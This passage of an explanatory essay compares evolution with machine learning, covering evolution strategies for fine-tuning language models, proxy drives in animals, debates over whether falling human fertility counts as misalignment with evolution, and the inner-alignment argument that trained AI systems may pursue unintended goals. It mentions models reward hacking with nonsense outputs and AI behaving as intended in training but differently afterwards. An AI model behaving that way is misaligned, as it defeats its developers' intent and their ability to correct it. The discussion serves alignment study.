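The proof shows that the two methods follow the same path on average, but not that they require the same amount of work. If σ is the typical change to one parameter, keeping only mutations that do not increase the loss moves a network along the gradient by an average of about 0.4σ per trial. A mutation to a million parameters has a total length of 1,000σ, so only about 0.04% of that length is movement along the gradient. The paths also no longer match when mutations are large, and the result does not extend to more elaborate schemes in which networks exchange parts or change their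 structure. The proof also assumes a fixed loss, which natural selection does not have.

### Evolution strategies in language models

Evolution strategies work more like an evolving population. At each step, a program makes several copies of a network, adds different random noise to each, and scores them. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise in the high-scoring copies and away from the noise in the low-scoring ones, and discards the copies. Low-scoring copies therefore help determine the next set of parameters, whereas in nature an animal that leaves no young has no such effect on the next generation. If the noise is Gaussian, with the same bell-curve spread in every direction, the average update is exactly the gradient of a smoothed objective. This objective is the average score over the neighbourhood of the current parameters, so the method works even when the score has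 no usable slope, as with a pass-or-fail check. It also suits scores that compare separate outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it with a reward that depends on both a model's direct answer and a second answer about its own knowledge.

Researchers long assumed that this would be hopeless for models with billions of parameters. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million parameters or fewer. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies to fine-tune all the parameters of seven language models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters each. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of about 36 percentage points. The gains from two standard reinforcement-learning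 algorithms, PPO and GRPO, averaged 18 and 21. (GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more probable.)

Later comparisons did not find such a large advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were about four points or less, but one was 22. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies slightly ahead of GRPO on three of four tasks after 100 steps and on all four after 300. The Countdown results show how much depends on the details of each experiment:

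| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues (100 steps) | Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 74.5% |

The first two rows use the same model and task, but GRPO's accuracy differs by more than 40 points between them. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the two groups' versions of GRPO, settings or tests may explain the gap. Evolution strategies seem able to compete with reinforcement learning at this scale, but these results don't show that either is generally better.

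A version of the method called EGGROLL uses much less memory and computing by restricting the form of the noise it adds. Kaya and Hashemi prove that its average update need not be the gradient of any objective, and they construct a case in which that update moves away from the best solution. This does not seem to cause much trouble in practice. Their modification, which scores each direction once instead of twice, significantly beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments with equal running time, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

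It is surprising that 30 copies are enough, because by the error formula above, an update from 30 random directions in a model with 4 billion parameters should have a cosine of only about 0.0001 with the gradient. Hoy and colleagues explain that most directions hardly affect performance on the task, so the network can move a long way in them without harm while it makes slow progress in the few that matter. The parameters take a random walk in the directions that don't matter, and the squared distance they cover should be α²*dT*/*N*, where α is the learning rate and *T* is the number of steps. For the settings in the experiment, this formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving 1.0 and 1.8, in a nearly perpendicular direction.

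Nearly all of the movement was therefore the counterpart of genetic drift, and like genetic drift it is weaker in larger populations. It can make the model worse at other tasks. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. (On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.) Abdi and colleagues found that performance on an older skill kept falling even after progress on Countdown had stopped. This happens because the method rescales the scores at every step, so the random walk continues with steps about as long even when there is little left to learn.

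Smoothing may also affect which solutions a method finds. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model solely for the shortness of its answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless there was a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. This never happened in their runs with evolution strategies, even without a penalty. They suggest that a trick which works only at precise parameter values scores badly when averaged over nearby values. The experiment used one model and one simple reward, so it is weak evidence that evolution strategies are generally less prone to exploiting flaws in a reward.

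Calculated gradients thus seem to have less effect on whether a pretrained model can learn a narrow task than on how much else changes in the model. Two methods can reach nearly the same score but leave a model with different knowledge and different bad habits, so the training objective alone does not determine how a system will behave. All these experiments began with models that gradient descent had already pretrained, so they are no evidence that 30 random copies would be enough to train such a model from scratch.

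## How selection gives organisms proxy goals

Selection responds to what animals do, whatever their reasons for doing it. Suppose one squirrel has an urge to bury nuts, while another has worked out that burying them will help it breed in spring. If they bury the same nuts in the same places, they are equally likely to survive the winter. Selection can't favour either motive until the two lead to different behaviour, so which one evolves depends largely on which is easier to produce and therefore appears first.

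### Why simple drives came first

An urge can evolve in small steps, each useful on its own. A squirrel slightly more inclined than its neighbours to bury spare food has a slightly better chance of surviving the winter, and later mutations can strengthen the inclination. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that to bury food as part of a plan, a squirrel would need a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and the links between them. A squirrel with only some of these ideas might hoard no better than before, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed.

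The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Our ancestors had a brain system that made them repeat whatever felt good, and connecting sweetness to it took relatively little genetic change. Rewarding good nutrition directly would have required genes that gave people a concept of health, gave them knowledge of which flavours indicate healthy food, and linked this knowledge to their appetites. Sweetness was a good enough substitute, because sweet foods usually supplied calories and calories were often scarce.

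Hunger, fear and lust depend on information an animal has at the time, such as an empty stomach, a predator's smell or the appearance of a possible mate. Offspring come much later and in small numbers. The economist Arthur Robson has argued that this makes them a poor basis for learning. An animal that found only offspring rewarding would have just a few results from which to learn what to eat, whereas one that finds certain nutrients rewarding can learn from every meal.

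Human ancestors already had these drives when they became able to make elaborate plans, and they used the new ability to get food, safety and sex. An explicit wish to reproduce would have helped only when the drives failed to promote reproduction, which happened less often in the conditions where the drives evolved. Those conditions have changed greatly since farming began, about 500 generations ago, but selection is slow. If one person in 10,000 had carried a mutation with a 1% reproductive advantage when farming began, only about 1.4% of people would carry it today.

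### Adaptation executers

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, extended this reasoning to behaviour in general. They write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that selection produced because it helped an organism's ancestors reproduce. An organism executes its adaptations when it behaves as they dispose it to, whether or not that behaviour still helps it reproduce.

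Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. A researcher who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and its availability during the Pleistocene, the ice-age period when much of human evolution took place. They add that some mechanisms do work by pursuing goals, but the goals are things like staying warm or protecting an infant, rather than maximising fitness.

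Not all biologists agreed. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour within a species could come from a single rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Austin Hughes objected that past advantages were a weak explanation for present behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides replied in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that present advantages cannot have built the mechanisms that now produce behaviour. Luck aside, an animal's behaviour suits its present surroundings only because they still resemble the ones in which its mechanisms evolved.

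Describing an animal as responding to cues can be compatible with describing it as maximising fitness. A chess program only executes instructions, yet people predict its moves well by assuming that it is trying to win, and biologists successfully treat animals as if they were maximising fitness. The two descriptions give different predictions when conditions change. A chess program can compare positions that are new to it because its instructions include a test for winning. An animal without a comparable test for fitness will keep responding to the old cues.

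Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with children on Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements where unrelated children grew up together in communal nurseries. As adults, they tended to avoid one another as sexual partners. The usual explanation is that people lose sexual interest in those they grew up with, which would have prevented inbreeding when children who grew up together were mostly siblings. Communal nurseries broke that connection. (Some later interviews with people raised on kibbutzim found less aversion than this account predicts.)

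Tooby and Cosmides go further and claim that a goal such as "maximise your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This seems too strong, since a person who has studied biology can understand the goal and could decide to pursue it. The argument from small steps supports the narrower conclusion that selection was unlikely to produce such a goal in animals that lacked the necessary concepts.

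### An economic model of tastes

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people value anything besides descendants if descendants are all that counts in evolution. They answer with a model of a single choice. An animal can accept or decline an option, such as eating some food it has found. Its chance of surviving long enough to reproduce is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it declines. Both chances vary from one occasion to the next, and the animal has only a noisy signal of each.

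The crucial assumption is that the animal converts every signal into an estimate by the same rule, even if some signals are more reliable than others. Selection cannot build in knowledge of which signals to trust. But it can adjust what the animal values. Let success be worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating be worth *y*. If δ is the animal's estimate of *p* − *q*, it eats whenever

y + δ > 0

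Let Δ be the true value of *p* − *q*. Provided that Δ does not fall, on average, as the animal's estimate of it rises, the best value of *y* satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The left-hand side is the average true benefit of eating when the animal is undecided. It should be zero, because if it were positive, a slightly stronger taste for food would lead the animal to eat on some of those occasions and, on average, benefit. A value of zero for *y* is therefore best only if eating actually makes no difference, on average, when the animal thinks it makes none. An animal that understood its situation perfectly would do best to care only about success.

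To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. Going without food always gives a one in three chance of success, but the animal perceives that chance as a random number between 0 and 1, which it treats as accurate.

| What the animal values | What it knows about going without food | Average chance of success |
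|---|---|---|
| Success only | A random impression | 50.0% |
| Success, and eating at a third of the value of success | A random impression | 52.5% |
| Success only | The true chance, one in three | 55.6% |

The taste for food recovers nearly half of what the animal loses through ignorance. It helps here because the random impressions average one half, so the animal is usually too optimistic about going hungry. But a taste or an aversion can help even when the animal is right on average about both options, because the benefit depends on its error in borderline cases.

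The less informative the animal's beliefs are, the stronger the taste should be. Suppose the true benefit of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. The best value for *y* is then 0.2, so the animal eats unless it thinks eating will lower its chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best value rises to 1, and the animal eats almost regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go long without blinking, since they hardly ever have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

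The model also applies to temptation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt but poor information about whether a famine is coming. Selection should therefore give the hunter's beliefs more influence over whether to hunt than over whether to eat a steak within reach. It could do this by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at. People who put the cashews away before dinner are responding to the same kind of temptation.

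Almost everything in the model depends on the assumption that a single rule covers all signals, and the two economists acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial without it. They defend the assumption by arguing that selection can adjust a taste more easily than it can build in knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can adjust the taste, however complicated the link between carrots and survival. A brain born knowing about vitamin A and its effects would require far more changes, and nobody can learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births. That defence is reasonable, but the model's animal still values success and would do worse if it didn't. The model therefore explains why selection adds a taste for food to a wish for success, but not why an organism would have no wish to reproduce at all. Explaining that requires the argument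 about small steps, or the limits of what genes can specify.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that people value food, health and sex, and ask how happiness should depend on the amount they get. They also assume that happiness has upper and lower limits, because a brain can produce only so much reward, and that people can't detect very small differences in how happy two options would make them.

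A hypothetical forager has happiness that runs from 0 to 1 and notices only differences of at least 0.05. One route yields an average of 48 fruits a day and another yields 52, with luck typically adding or removing about 10. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 200, the routes would differ by only 0.02 in expected happiness, which is too little for the forager to notice. If happiness were instead 0 below 50 fruits and 1 from 50 upwards, the better route would reach 50 on about 58% of days and the worse one on about 42%. The forager would easily notice the resulting difference of 0.16 in expected happiness.

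Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best shape under their assumptions. The step has to move as opportunities change, since a threshold of 50 is useless to someone choosing between routes that yield 150 and 160. They show that it should follow what the forager can expect, judging by past results and what others bring home. People therefore get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours, and their happiness keeps returning to its usual level. If this is right, a desire for food doesn't even aim at a fixed amount of food. However, the model describes an idealised end point of selection in ancestral conditions. Its agreement with habituation and envy is also weak evidence for it, because both were well known before anyone built the model.

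Selection can also favour behaviour that looks wrong for the individual when everyone faces the same risk, as with the desert seeds that stay dormant in case of drought. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in which one action succeeds in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, and anyone who chooses wrongly leaves no offspring. A line grows fastest in the long run if its members divide 80 to 20 between the two actions. Each member then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for an individual who always chooses the action that succeeds more often. Better information about the odds would not remove this gap, because it comes from the shared risk.

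### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possible, so a single copy can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 800 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 36 bits. Listing every connection this way would take more than half a million times the genome's capacity, even without recording how strong each connection is.

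The genome instead supplies rules for growing a brain, signals that act as rewards, and rules for how experience changes the brain's connections. Short rules can produce large and intricate structures, so animals can have innate abilities despite the genome's limited space. For example, frogs have cells in the retina that respond to small moving objects such as insects without having to learn to. This fixed arrangement works because insects cast much the same kind of image on every frog's eye.

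"Copies of my genes" has no characteristic look, sound or smell. Only someone who has learned some biology has the concept, and the connections that store it presumably differ between brains, depending on what each person learned and in what order. So a gene that acts while the brain is growing has no fixed place to attach a reward. Relatedness poses the same problem, and the proposed solution in the kibbutz case is a cue, growing up together.

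The cue also shows that genes can influence how people feel about things they learn. No genome contains a description of a particular brother, but a rule that lowers sexual interest in childhood companions can still pick him out, once experience has supplied his face. A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to its mother in a similar way, by following the first large moving object it sees. Selection can therefore attach value to a learned idea when some simple and dependable sign accompanies it. For reproduction in general, the available signs were things like sexual pleasure and the sight of a helpless infant, and these became goals in their own right. (Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, so it does not have to work through a genome.)

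### When proxies fail

A crude cue can work well as long as an animal rarely meets anything that imitates it. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described an example in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). Experimenters offered oystercatchers, which are shorebirds, a choice of three eggs to sit on. One was the size of their own, another was the size of a herring gull's, and the third was twice as long as the gull's. The birds mostly chose the largest, although no oystercatcher could have laid it. Biologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated object that provokes a stronger response than the real thing.

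An oystercatcher's preference for larger eggs does almost no harm on an ordinary beach, because there are no giant eggs near its nest. The preference may even help the bird choose well among real eggs. A flaw like this is harmful only where something in the environment exploits it, as cuckoo chicks do when they beg so vigorously that smaller birds wear themselves out feeding them.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. To test the attraction, they set four of the short brown bottles on open ground where flying males could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all. According to the passages quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the males stayed on the bottles until the researchers removed them, and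 one didn't let go even while ants were biting it.

Male beetles had evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find, because larger females carry more eggs, Gwynne told Live Science in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011). That preference needed no upper limit as long as the largest brown object with the right texture was always a beetle. The bottles were brown and shiny, and small bumps near the base reflected light much as a female's dimpled wing covers do. This explanation rests mainly on the resemblance, since the test involved only four bottles and six beetles, too few to show which feature mattered most.

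Mating errors usually do males little harm, Gwynne added, because sperm takes little energy to make. These errors did more harm because the beetles didn't give up, and ants pulled some of them off the bottles and killed them. A conservation textbook calls the case an evolutionary trap, in which a change in the environment leads animals to prefer something that lowers their fitness. Gwynne thought females were probably losing mates too, but neither he nor Rentz measured the effect on the population.

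After sea turtle hatchlings dig themselves out of the sand, they crawl towards short-wavelength light and away from raised dark shapes such as dunes, according to *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*. These cues lead them to the sea on a dark beach, but artificial light near a town can lead them to a car park instead.

*Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* tested whether lights still attract hatchlings once they are in the water. Forty young green turtles fitted with miniature acoustic transmitters swam through an array of 36 underwater receivers, 20 of them exposed to an artificial light and the others in natural conditions. With the light on, 88% of the tracks headed towards it. The hatchlings exposed to the light spent an average of 19.5 minutes inside the array, compared with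 15.8 minutes for the others. Strong offshore currents affected the direction of the unlit group but had little or no effect on the group exposed to the light.

The extra time near shore probably exposes hatchlings to more predators, but the experiment only tracked where they swam and didn't measure survival. Biologists have found effects of artificial light in all seven species of marine turtle. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* explains that it is still hard to estimate how much the resulting deaths reduce turtle numbers over the long term, because turtles take decades to mature.

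The damage a misleading cue does depends on how often animals meet it, how harmful each mistake is and whether they can recover from it. An oystercatcher may never see a giant egg, and someone who feels no attraction to childhood companions can usually find a partner elsewhere. A turtle hatchling travels to the sea only once, so it can't learn from going the wrong way. Selection might eventually favour hatchlings that ignore street lamps, but only if hatchlings already vary in how they respond to the lamps, and the change would be slow because generations are decades apart.

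All these examples involve a loss of fitness, which an animal need not experience as harm. Being eaten by ants is bad for a beetle by any standard, but people who use contraception may have fewer children and be quite content.

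## Whether humans count as a failure to meet evolution's objective

Writers on AI disagree about whether humans are a failure by evolution's standard. Humans vastly outnumber every other ape, but hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. A couple who use contraception and raise one child, for example, may be happy with their lives, although they could have left many more descendants. The answer depends on what one counts (copies of genes, heritable traits, an individual's descendants or the whole species), over what period, and whether one judges people by what they do or by what they want.

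### Offers that people refuse

Nate Soares judges whether humans meet evolution's objective by what they want. The essay *Deprecated*, an attempt to refute him that was later withdrawn by its author, quotes several of his thought experiments. In one, someone offers to kill you now and turn your atoms into whatever would best spread your genes. A person who cared only about inclusive fitness would accept at once, but most people find the offer abhorrent. In another, your children will exchange their biological bodies for silicon ones without genomes. Soares expects that most parents would not think this destroyed nearly everything of value about their children.

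He also points out that once people understood how sex leads to descendants, they invented condoms rather than starting to have sex for the sake of descendants.

Refusing to be killed shows only that fitness is not a person's sole aim, since someone can badly want descendants and also want to stay alive. A better test is whether people take easy opportunities to have more children. TekhneMakre points out in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) that a man can father far more children by donating sperm than by raising a family, yet few men are very interested. Some fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm to treat patients. But a commenter on *Deprecated* who had read about some of these doctors writes that none of them seems to have paid surrogate mothers to have more of his children, though they could have afforded to.

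*Deprecated* objects that its author has, since her first pregnancy, felt like part of an organism that spans generations, and that its survival matters more to her than her own. A reply says this looks like ordinary parental love. Inclusive fitness gives a child a weight of 1/2 and a first cousin 1/8, so someone who valued fitness itself would have cared about each first cousin a quarter as much as about a child, even before becoming a parent. Love for one's children is a proxy for fitness, though one of the closest.

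### How far births fall short

Women had almost 5 children each on average in 1950 and have about 2.2 today, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*. The figure is 1.5 to 1.6 in many rich countries, 1 in China and 0.8 in South Korea. It is highest in Somalia and Chad, at 5.9.

The world may now be below replacement level, the birth rate at which each generation is as large as the one before. Replacement level is about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the world figure nearer 2.20, because more children die in poor countries. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that they estimate the actual rate in 2026 at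 2.19 at most, compared with the United Nations projection of 2.23. A difference of 0.01 between the actual rate and replacement level is too small to settle whether the world is below replacement.

Much higher birth rates are clearly possible. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) recounts that Benjamin Franklin assumed women in colonial America had eight children each, four of whom died young. In a rich country today, nearly all eight would survive. Yet women in many rich countries have only about a quarter as many children as women in Somalia and Chad, who have far less money and medical care.

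In principle, a small family could lead to more descendants later if the children had better prospects. But for a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with six, each of the two would need to have three times as many children as each of the six. In countries where small families are the norm, children from smaller families do not usually have that many more children.

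Because relative fitness always averages 1, each additional child adds more to a parent's relative fitness when the birth rate falls. A woman with four children has a relative fitness of about 1.8 if other women average 2.2 children, but 5 if they average 0.8. The argument that humans fail evolution's objective therefore depends on the opportunities people pass up to raise their relative fitness, which have grown as births have fallen.

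### Success measured in numbers

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolutionary success should be measured by species, and that humans are an enormous success. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. There were 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to Telangana Today's *Global population to touch 10.3 billion by 2080, projects UN*. That is more than 10,000 times the present population of any other great ape species, none of which reaches 820,000.

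Cannell considers it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals breed. In his view, a real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. He argues that if this happened often, archaeologists would have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants. But they haven't found ruins of any other technological species, whether it failed or succeeded, and we can infer little from one case about how often such species fail.

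TekhneMakre replies that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies, so a gene can spread while lowering everyone's fitness, as refusing to help did in the earlier example. Cannell answers that this changes nothing, because humans score well on any reasonable measure. Humans do score well on measures based on population size, but we can't tell from the number of humans whether individuals make the most of their opportunities to reproduce.

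A species' numbers are also a poor guide to its motives. A commenter on Cannell's essay suggests measuring success by a species' total body mass, and notes that cattle would then beat humans because people breed them for food. That would not show that cattle have especially well-designed goals. TekhneMakre similarly argues that humans developed technology for their own reasons and became more numerous as a result.

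The fall in child deaths strengthens Cannell's argument. It is the main reason the human population grew so fast in the last two centuries, and parents have always wanted their children to live. Here an evolved motive combined with new knowledge to produce far more surviving descendants than before.

The score also depends on when one stops counting. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. AEI, an American think tank, cites a calculation by Dean Spears and colleagues that if the birth rate settled at 1.2 children per woman, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, compared with some 120 billion so far. At that rate, a population of 9 billion would shrink to 820,000 in about 17 generations, or roughly 500 years, and humans would no longer outnumber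 other apes by much.

Cannell objects that only the record so far counts as evidence, and that assuming humans will fail is circular. The objection is fair against anyone who assumes that AI will cause human extinction, since the comparison with evolution was supposed to help establish that. It does not apply to the fall in births, which has already happened. But no one can know that a fertility rate of 1.2 would last for 500 years, so the fall is not evidence of eventual extinction.

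### Traits, molecules and survival

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts that people might fail to reproduce as much as they could, but argues that Soares and others have misdescribed what evolution selects for. "Gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, animals would fill their cells with spare DNA, which would take very little energy or material. They generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei as they mature. Selection favours heritable traits, and DNA spreads because it carries them. The essay concludes that people who want a future full of people like themselves want roughly what selection favours.

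The first half of this argument is right, and it weakens the example of the silicon children. If those children had offspring who resembled them, traits would still pass from parent to offspring. According to a reply to Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023), there is no correct answer to whether this would count as success. All animal genes so far have been made of DNA, so the history of animal evolution fits "spread genes made of DNA" and "spread genes made of anything" equally well.

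The second half of the argument confuses the traits people share with the ones that distinguish them. Selection has no effect on a trait that everyone has. Someone who hopes humanity will flourish, but has no children and doesn't help relatives have them, does nothing to spread their own genetic variants. Wanting children of one's own is much closer to the target, but most people who want children want only a few. As a comment on the essay puts it, people do far better than chance at reproducing, but far worse than they could.

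The essay also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have resulted in fewer people, because our other interests led to industrial civilisation. A commenter doubts that anyone could measure this. Even if it is true, industry benefited everyone, including people with stronger urges to reproduce, so it would not have given those with weaker urges an advantage over their neighbours.

Grace broadens the target much further, proposing that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever continues to exist. She suggests that humans may do extremely well by this standard if they settle other galaxies. One reply is that nothing in the Price equation rewards total existence, and selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction. Another is that survival helps with almost any goal. Even a species that wanted only to make art would have reason to survive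 and spread, so surviving and spreading would not show that a species' goals matched what selection had favoured.

### Whether fitness is a target at all

Some writers reject the question because they think fitness only measures how strongly selection acts on a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes pale mice starts with equal numbers of pale and dark ones, and lets every pale mouse breed but only half of the dark ones. If all the breeding mice have equally large litters, two thirds of the next generation will be pale. The pale mice were twice as fit as the dark ones, but the breeder was selecting for colour, and fitness only measures how strongly. On this view, nature is like a breeder whose tastes keep changing. It favours dark fur on lava and pale fur on sand, and in humans it favoured a mixture of desires, including those for sex, status, food and children.

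If selection favoured certain desires, people have not abandoned what it favoured, because they still have those desires. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglecting or killing newborns. How many children they wanted has always depended partly on whether children were an economic help or a burden. Small families may therefore result from ordinary human motives in a society where children are expensive.

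The usual reply is that all these changes share a criterion. A Go-playing program needs different tactics against different opponents, but the criterion in every game is winning. Similarly, owls, droughts and diseases favour different traits, but the traits all spread by raising their carriers' inclusive fitness. The comparison with the breeder fails here because the breeder's preference for pale fur exists before any mouse reproduces and explains which mice do. Nature has no such preference, and only their effect on reproduction connects dark fur on lava with a taste for sugar.

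A common criterion is not the same as a goal, however, since selection acted only on what people's motives led to. The objection is right that people have many different desires and that most of them are old. But the case for failure requires only that these old desires now lead to far fewer descendants than people could have, which the birth figures confirm.

### Whether selection will favour wanting children

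If some people want children more than others do partly because of their genes, those genes should become more common. Cannell relies on this as a safeguard, and *Deprecated* predicted that people who plan their lives around having children would soon be the majority. Twin studies suggest that genes account for some of the variation in family size, although the share differs between countries and generations. But genes can also affect family size in other ways, such as by making people less careful with contraception, so large families may become more common without any stronger wish for children.

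Fisher's theorem can be used to estimate how fast selection might raise birth rates. Suppose women in some country have 1.5 children on average, the variance is also 1.5, and, purely for illustration, a tenth of that variance is genetic in Fisher's sense. Selection then raises the average by 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.1 children in the first generation. If nothing else changed, the average would reach 2.1 after about seven generations, or some 200 years. If only a hundredth of the variance were genetic, this would take more than 2,000 years.

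The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen by more than one per generation since 1950, over ten times as fast as selection would raise it in the faster example. Whatever is lowering birth rates could easily outweigh selection for a long time. It could also change which genes lead to large families, and therefore which genes selection favours.

Culture can spread large families without any genetic change. Suppose women in a religious community that makes up 0.1% of a country have six children each, while other women have 1.5. If a fifth of the community's children leave and have smaller families like their neighbours, the community will be a majority after seven generations, but if four fifths leave, its share will fall. A comment on *Deprecated* suggests that genes and culture could work together if selection favoured people who readily take to a way of life like that of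 the Amish, a North American Christian group known for large families. That disposition would be easier to evolve than an explicit wish for inclusive fitness, because customs provide recognisable cues.

So far there is little sign of a recovery. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories where the fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those have fallen below 1.5 again. Yearly rates can dip and recover just because women have their children later. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) also look at how many children women have over their whole lives, and find that this number has not rebounded where it has become low. They conclude that low fertility will probably last. These records cover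 at most a few generations, so they cannot rule out a slow genetic response, but they show that people should not count on a quick one.

### Motives and the selection criterion

By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer says that humans are misaligned with evolution's goals, because a process without plans or preferences about the future has no goals. TekhneMakre instead uses the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process strongly selects for one thing but produces a planner that pursues something else. Cannell accepts that brains pursue proxies and that individuals differ greatly in how closely their motives match fitness. He still considers the overall result a success, but he is judging by the species' numbers, so his view is compatible with TekhneMakre's claim about motives.

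Humans are therefore a case in which motives differ from the selection criterion, whether or not anyone calls it a failure. How much the difference matters depends on the conditions in which people act on those motives. India's birth rate was 6.0 in 1963, when child survival was improving and the population was growing rapidly. It is now 1.98, according to *The Great Filter hypothesis*. Two generations are far too few for selection to have changed people's motives much, so nearly all of that fall must come from changes in how Indians live.

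## Whether AI training produces proxy goals in the same way

An AI system could do what its developers want during training and something else afterwards, even if its goals stay the same, much as family sizes in India fell without a change in people's evolved motives. Hubinger and colleagues argue that capable AI systems may well behave this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argue that they probably will. Evolution is only part of the case for this, so the case may still hold if the comparison is flawed.

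### The premises of the argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Training changes a model according to what the model does, whatever goal lies behind it.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training.
3. Training tends to produce whichever of these goals is easiest to reach by small improvements, and this may not be the one the developers intended.
4. Goals that led to the same behaviour in training lead to different behaviour when the system has new options.

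If all four hold, a system may skilfully pursue a goal that nobody chose.

The claim that training responds to behaviour needs no support from biology, because the loss or reward depends on the model's output. Developers sometimes add a penalty for large parameters, but this controls what happens inside the model only very coarsely. The claim that many goals fit the same behaviour doesn't need biology either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well in these mazes, but they will go to different places in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

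Training data can show what the reward depends on and still not favour the right goal. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the lamp and not from the button. But an agent that values pressing the button will press it exactly as often as one that values the lamp being on, so both earn the same reward.

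It is less certain that training favours the goal that is easiest to learn. Evolution is evidence that it does, since simple drives such as hunger appeared long before any animal could understand reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons that apply to any system built by trial and improvement. A system that valued only its training objective would have to work out why each intermediate step served that objective. In their example, a child who valued only the spread of its genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need this reasoning. Knowing how a proxy leads to reward also doesn't much help a system that can't yet achieve the proxy. They therefore expect systems to become good at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to acquire the intended goal later. These reasons are weaker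 if the intended goal is itself easy to learn.

Different goals can lead to different behaviour, almost by definition. How soon this happens and how much harm it does are empirical questions. Evolution is relevant because humans are the only known case in which a blind process produced general intelligence and the resulting minds then gained far more options.

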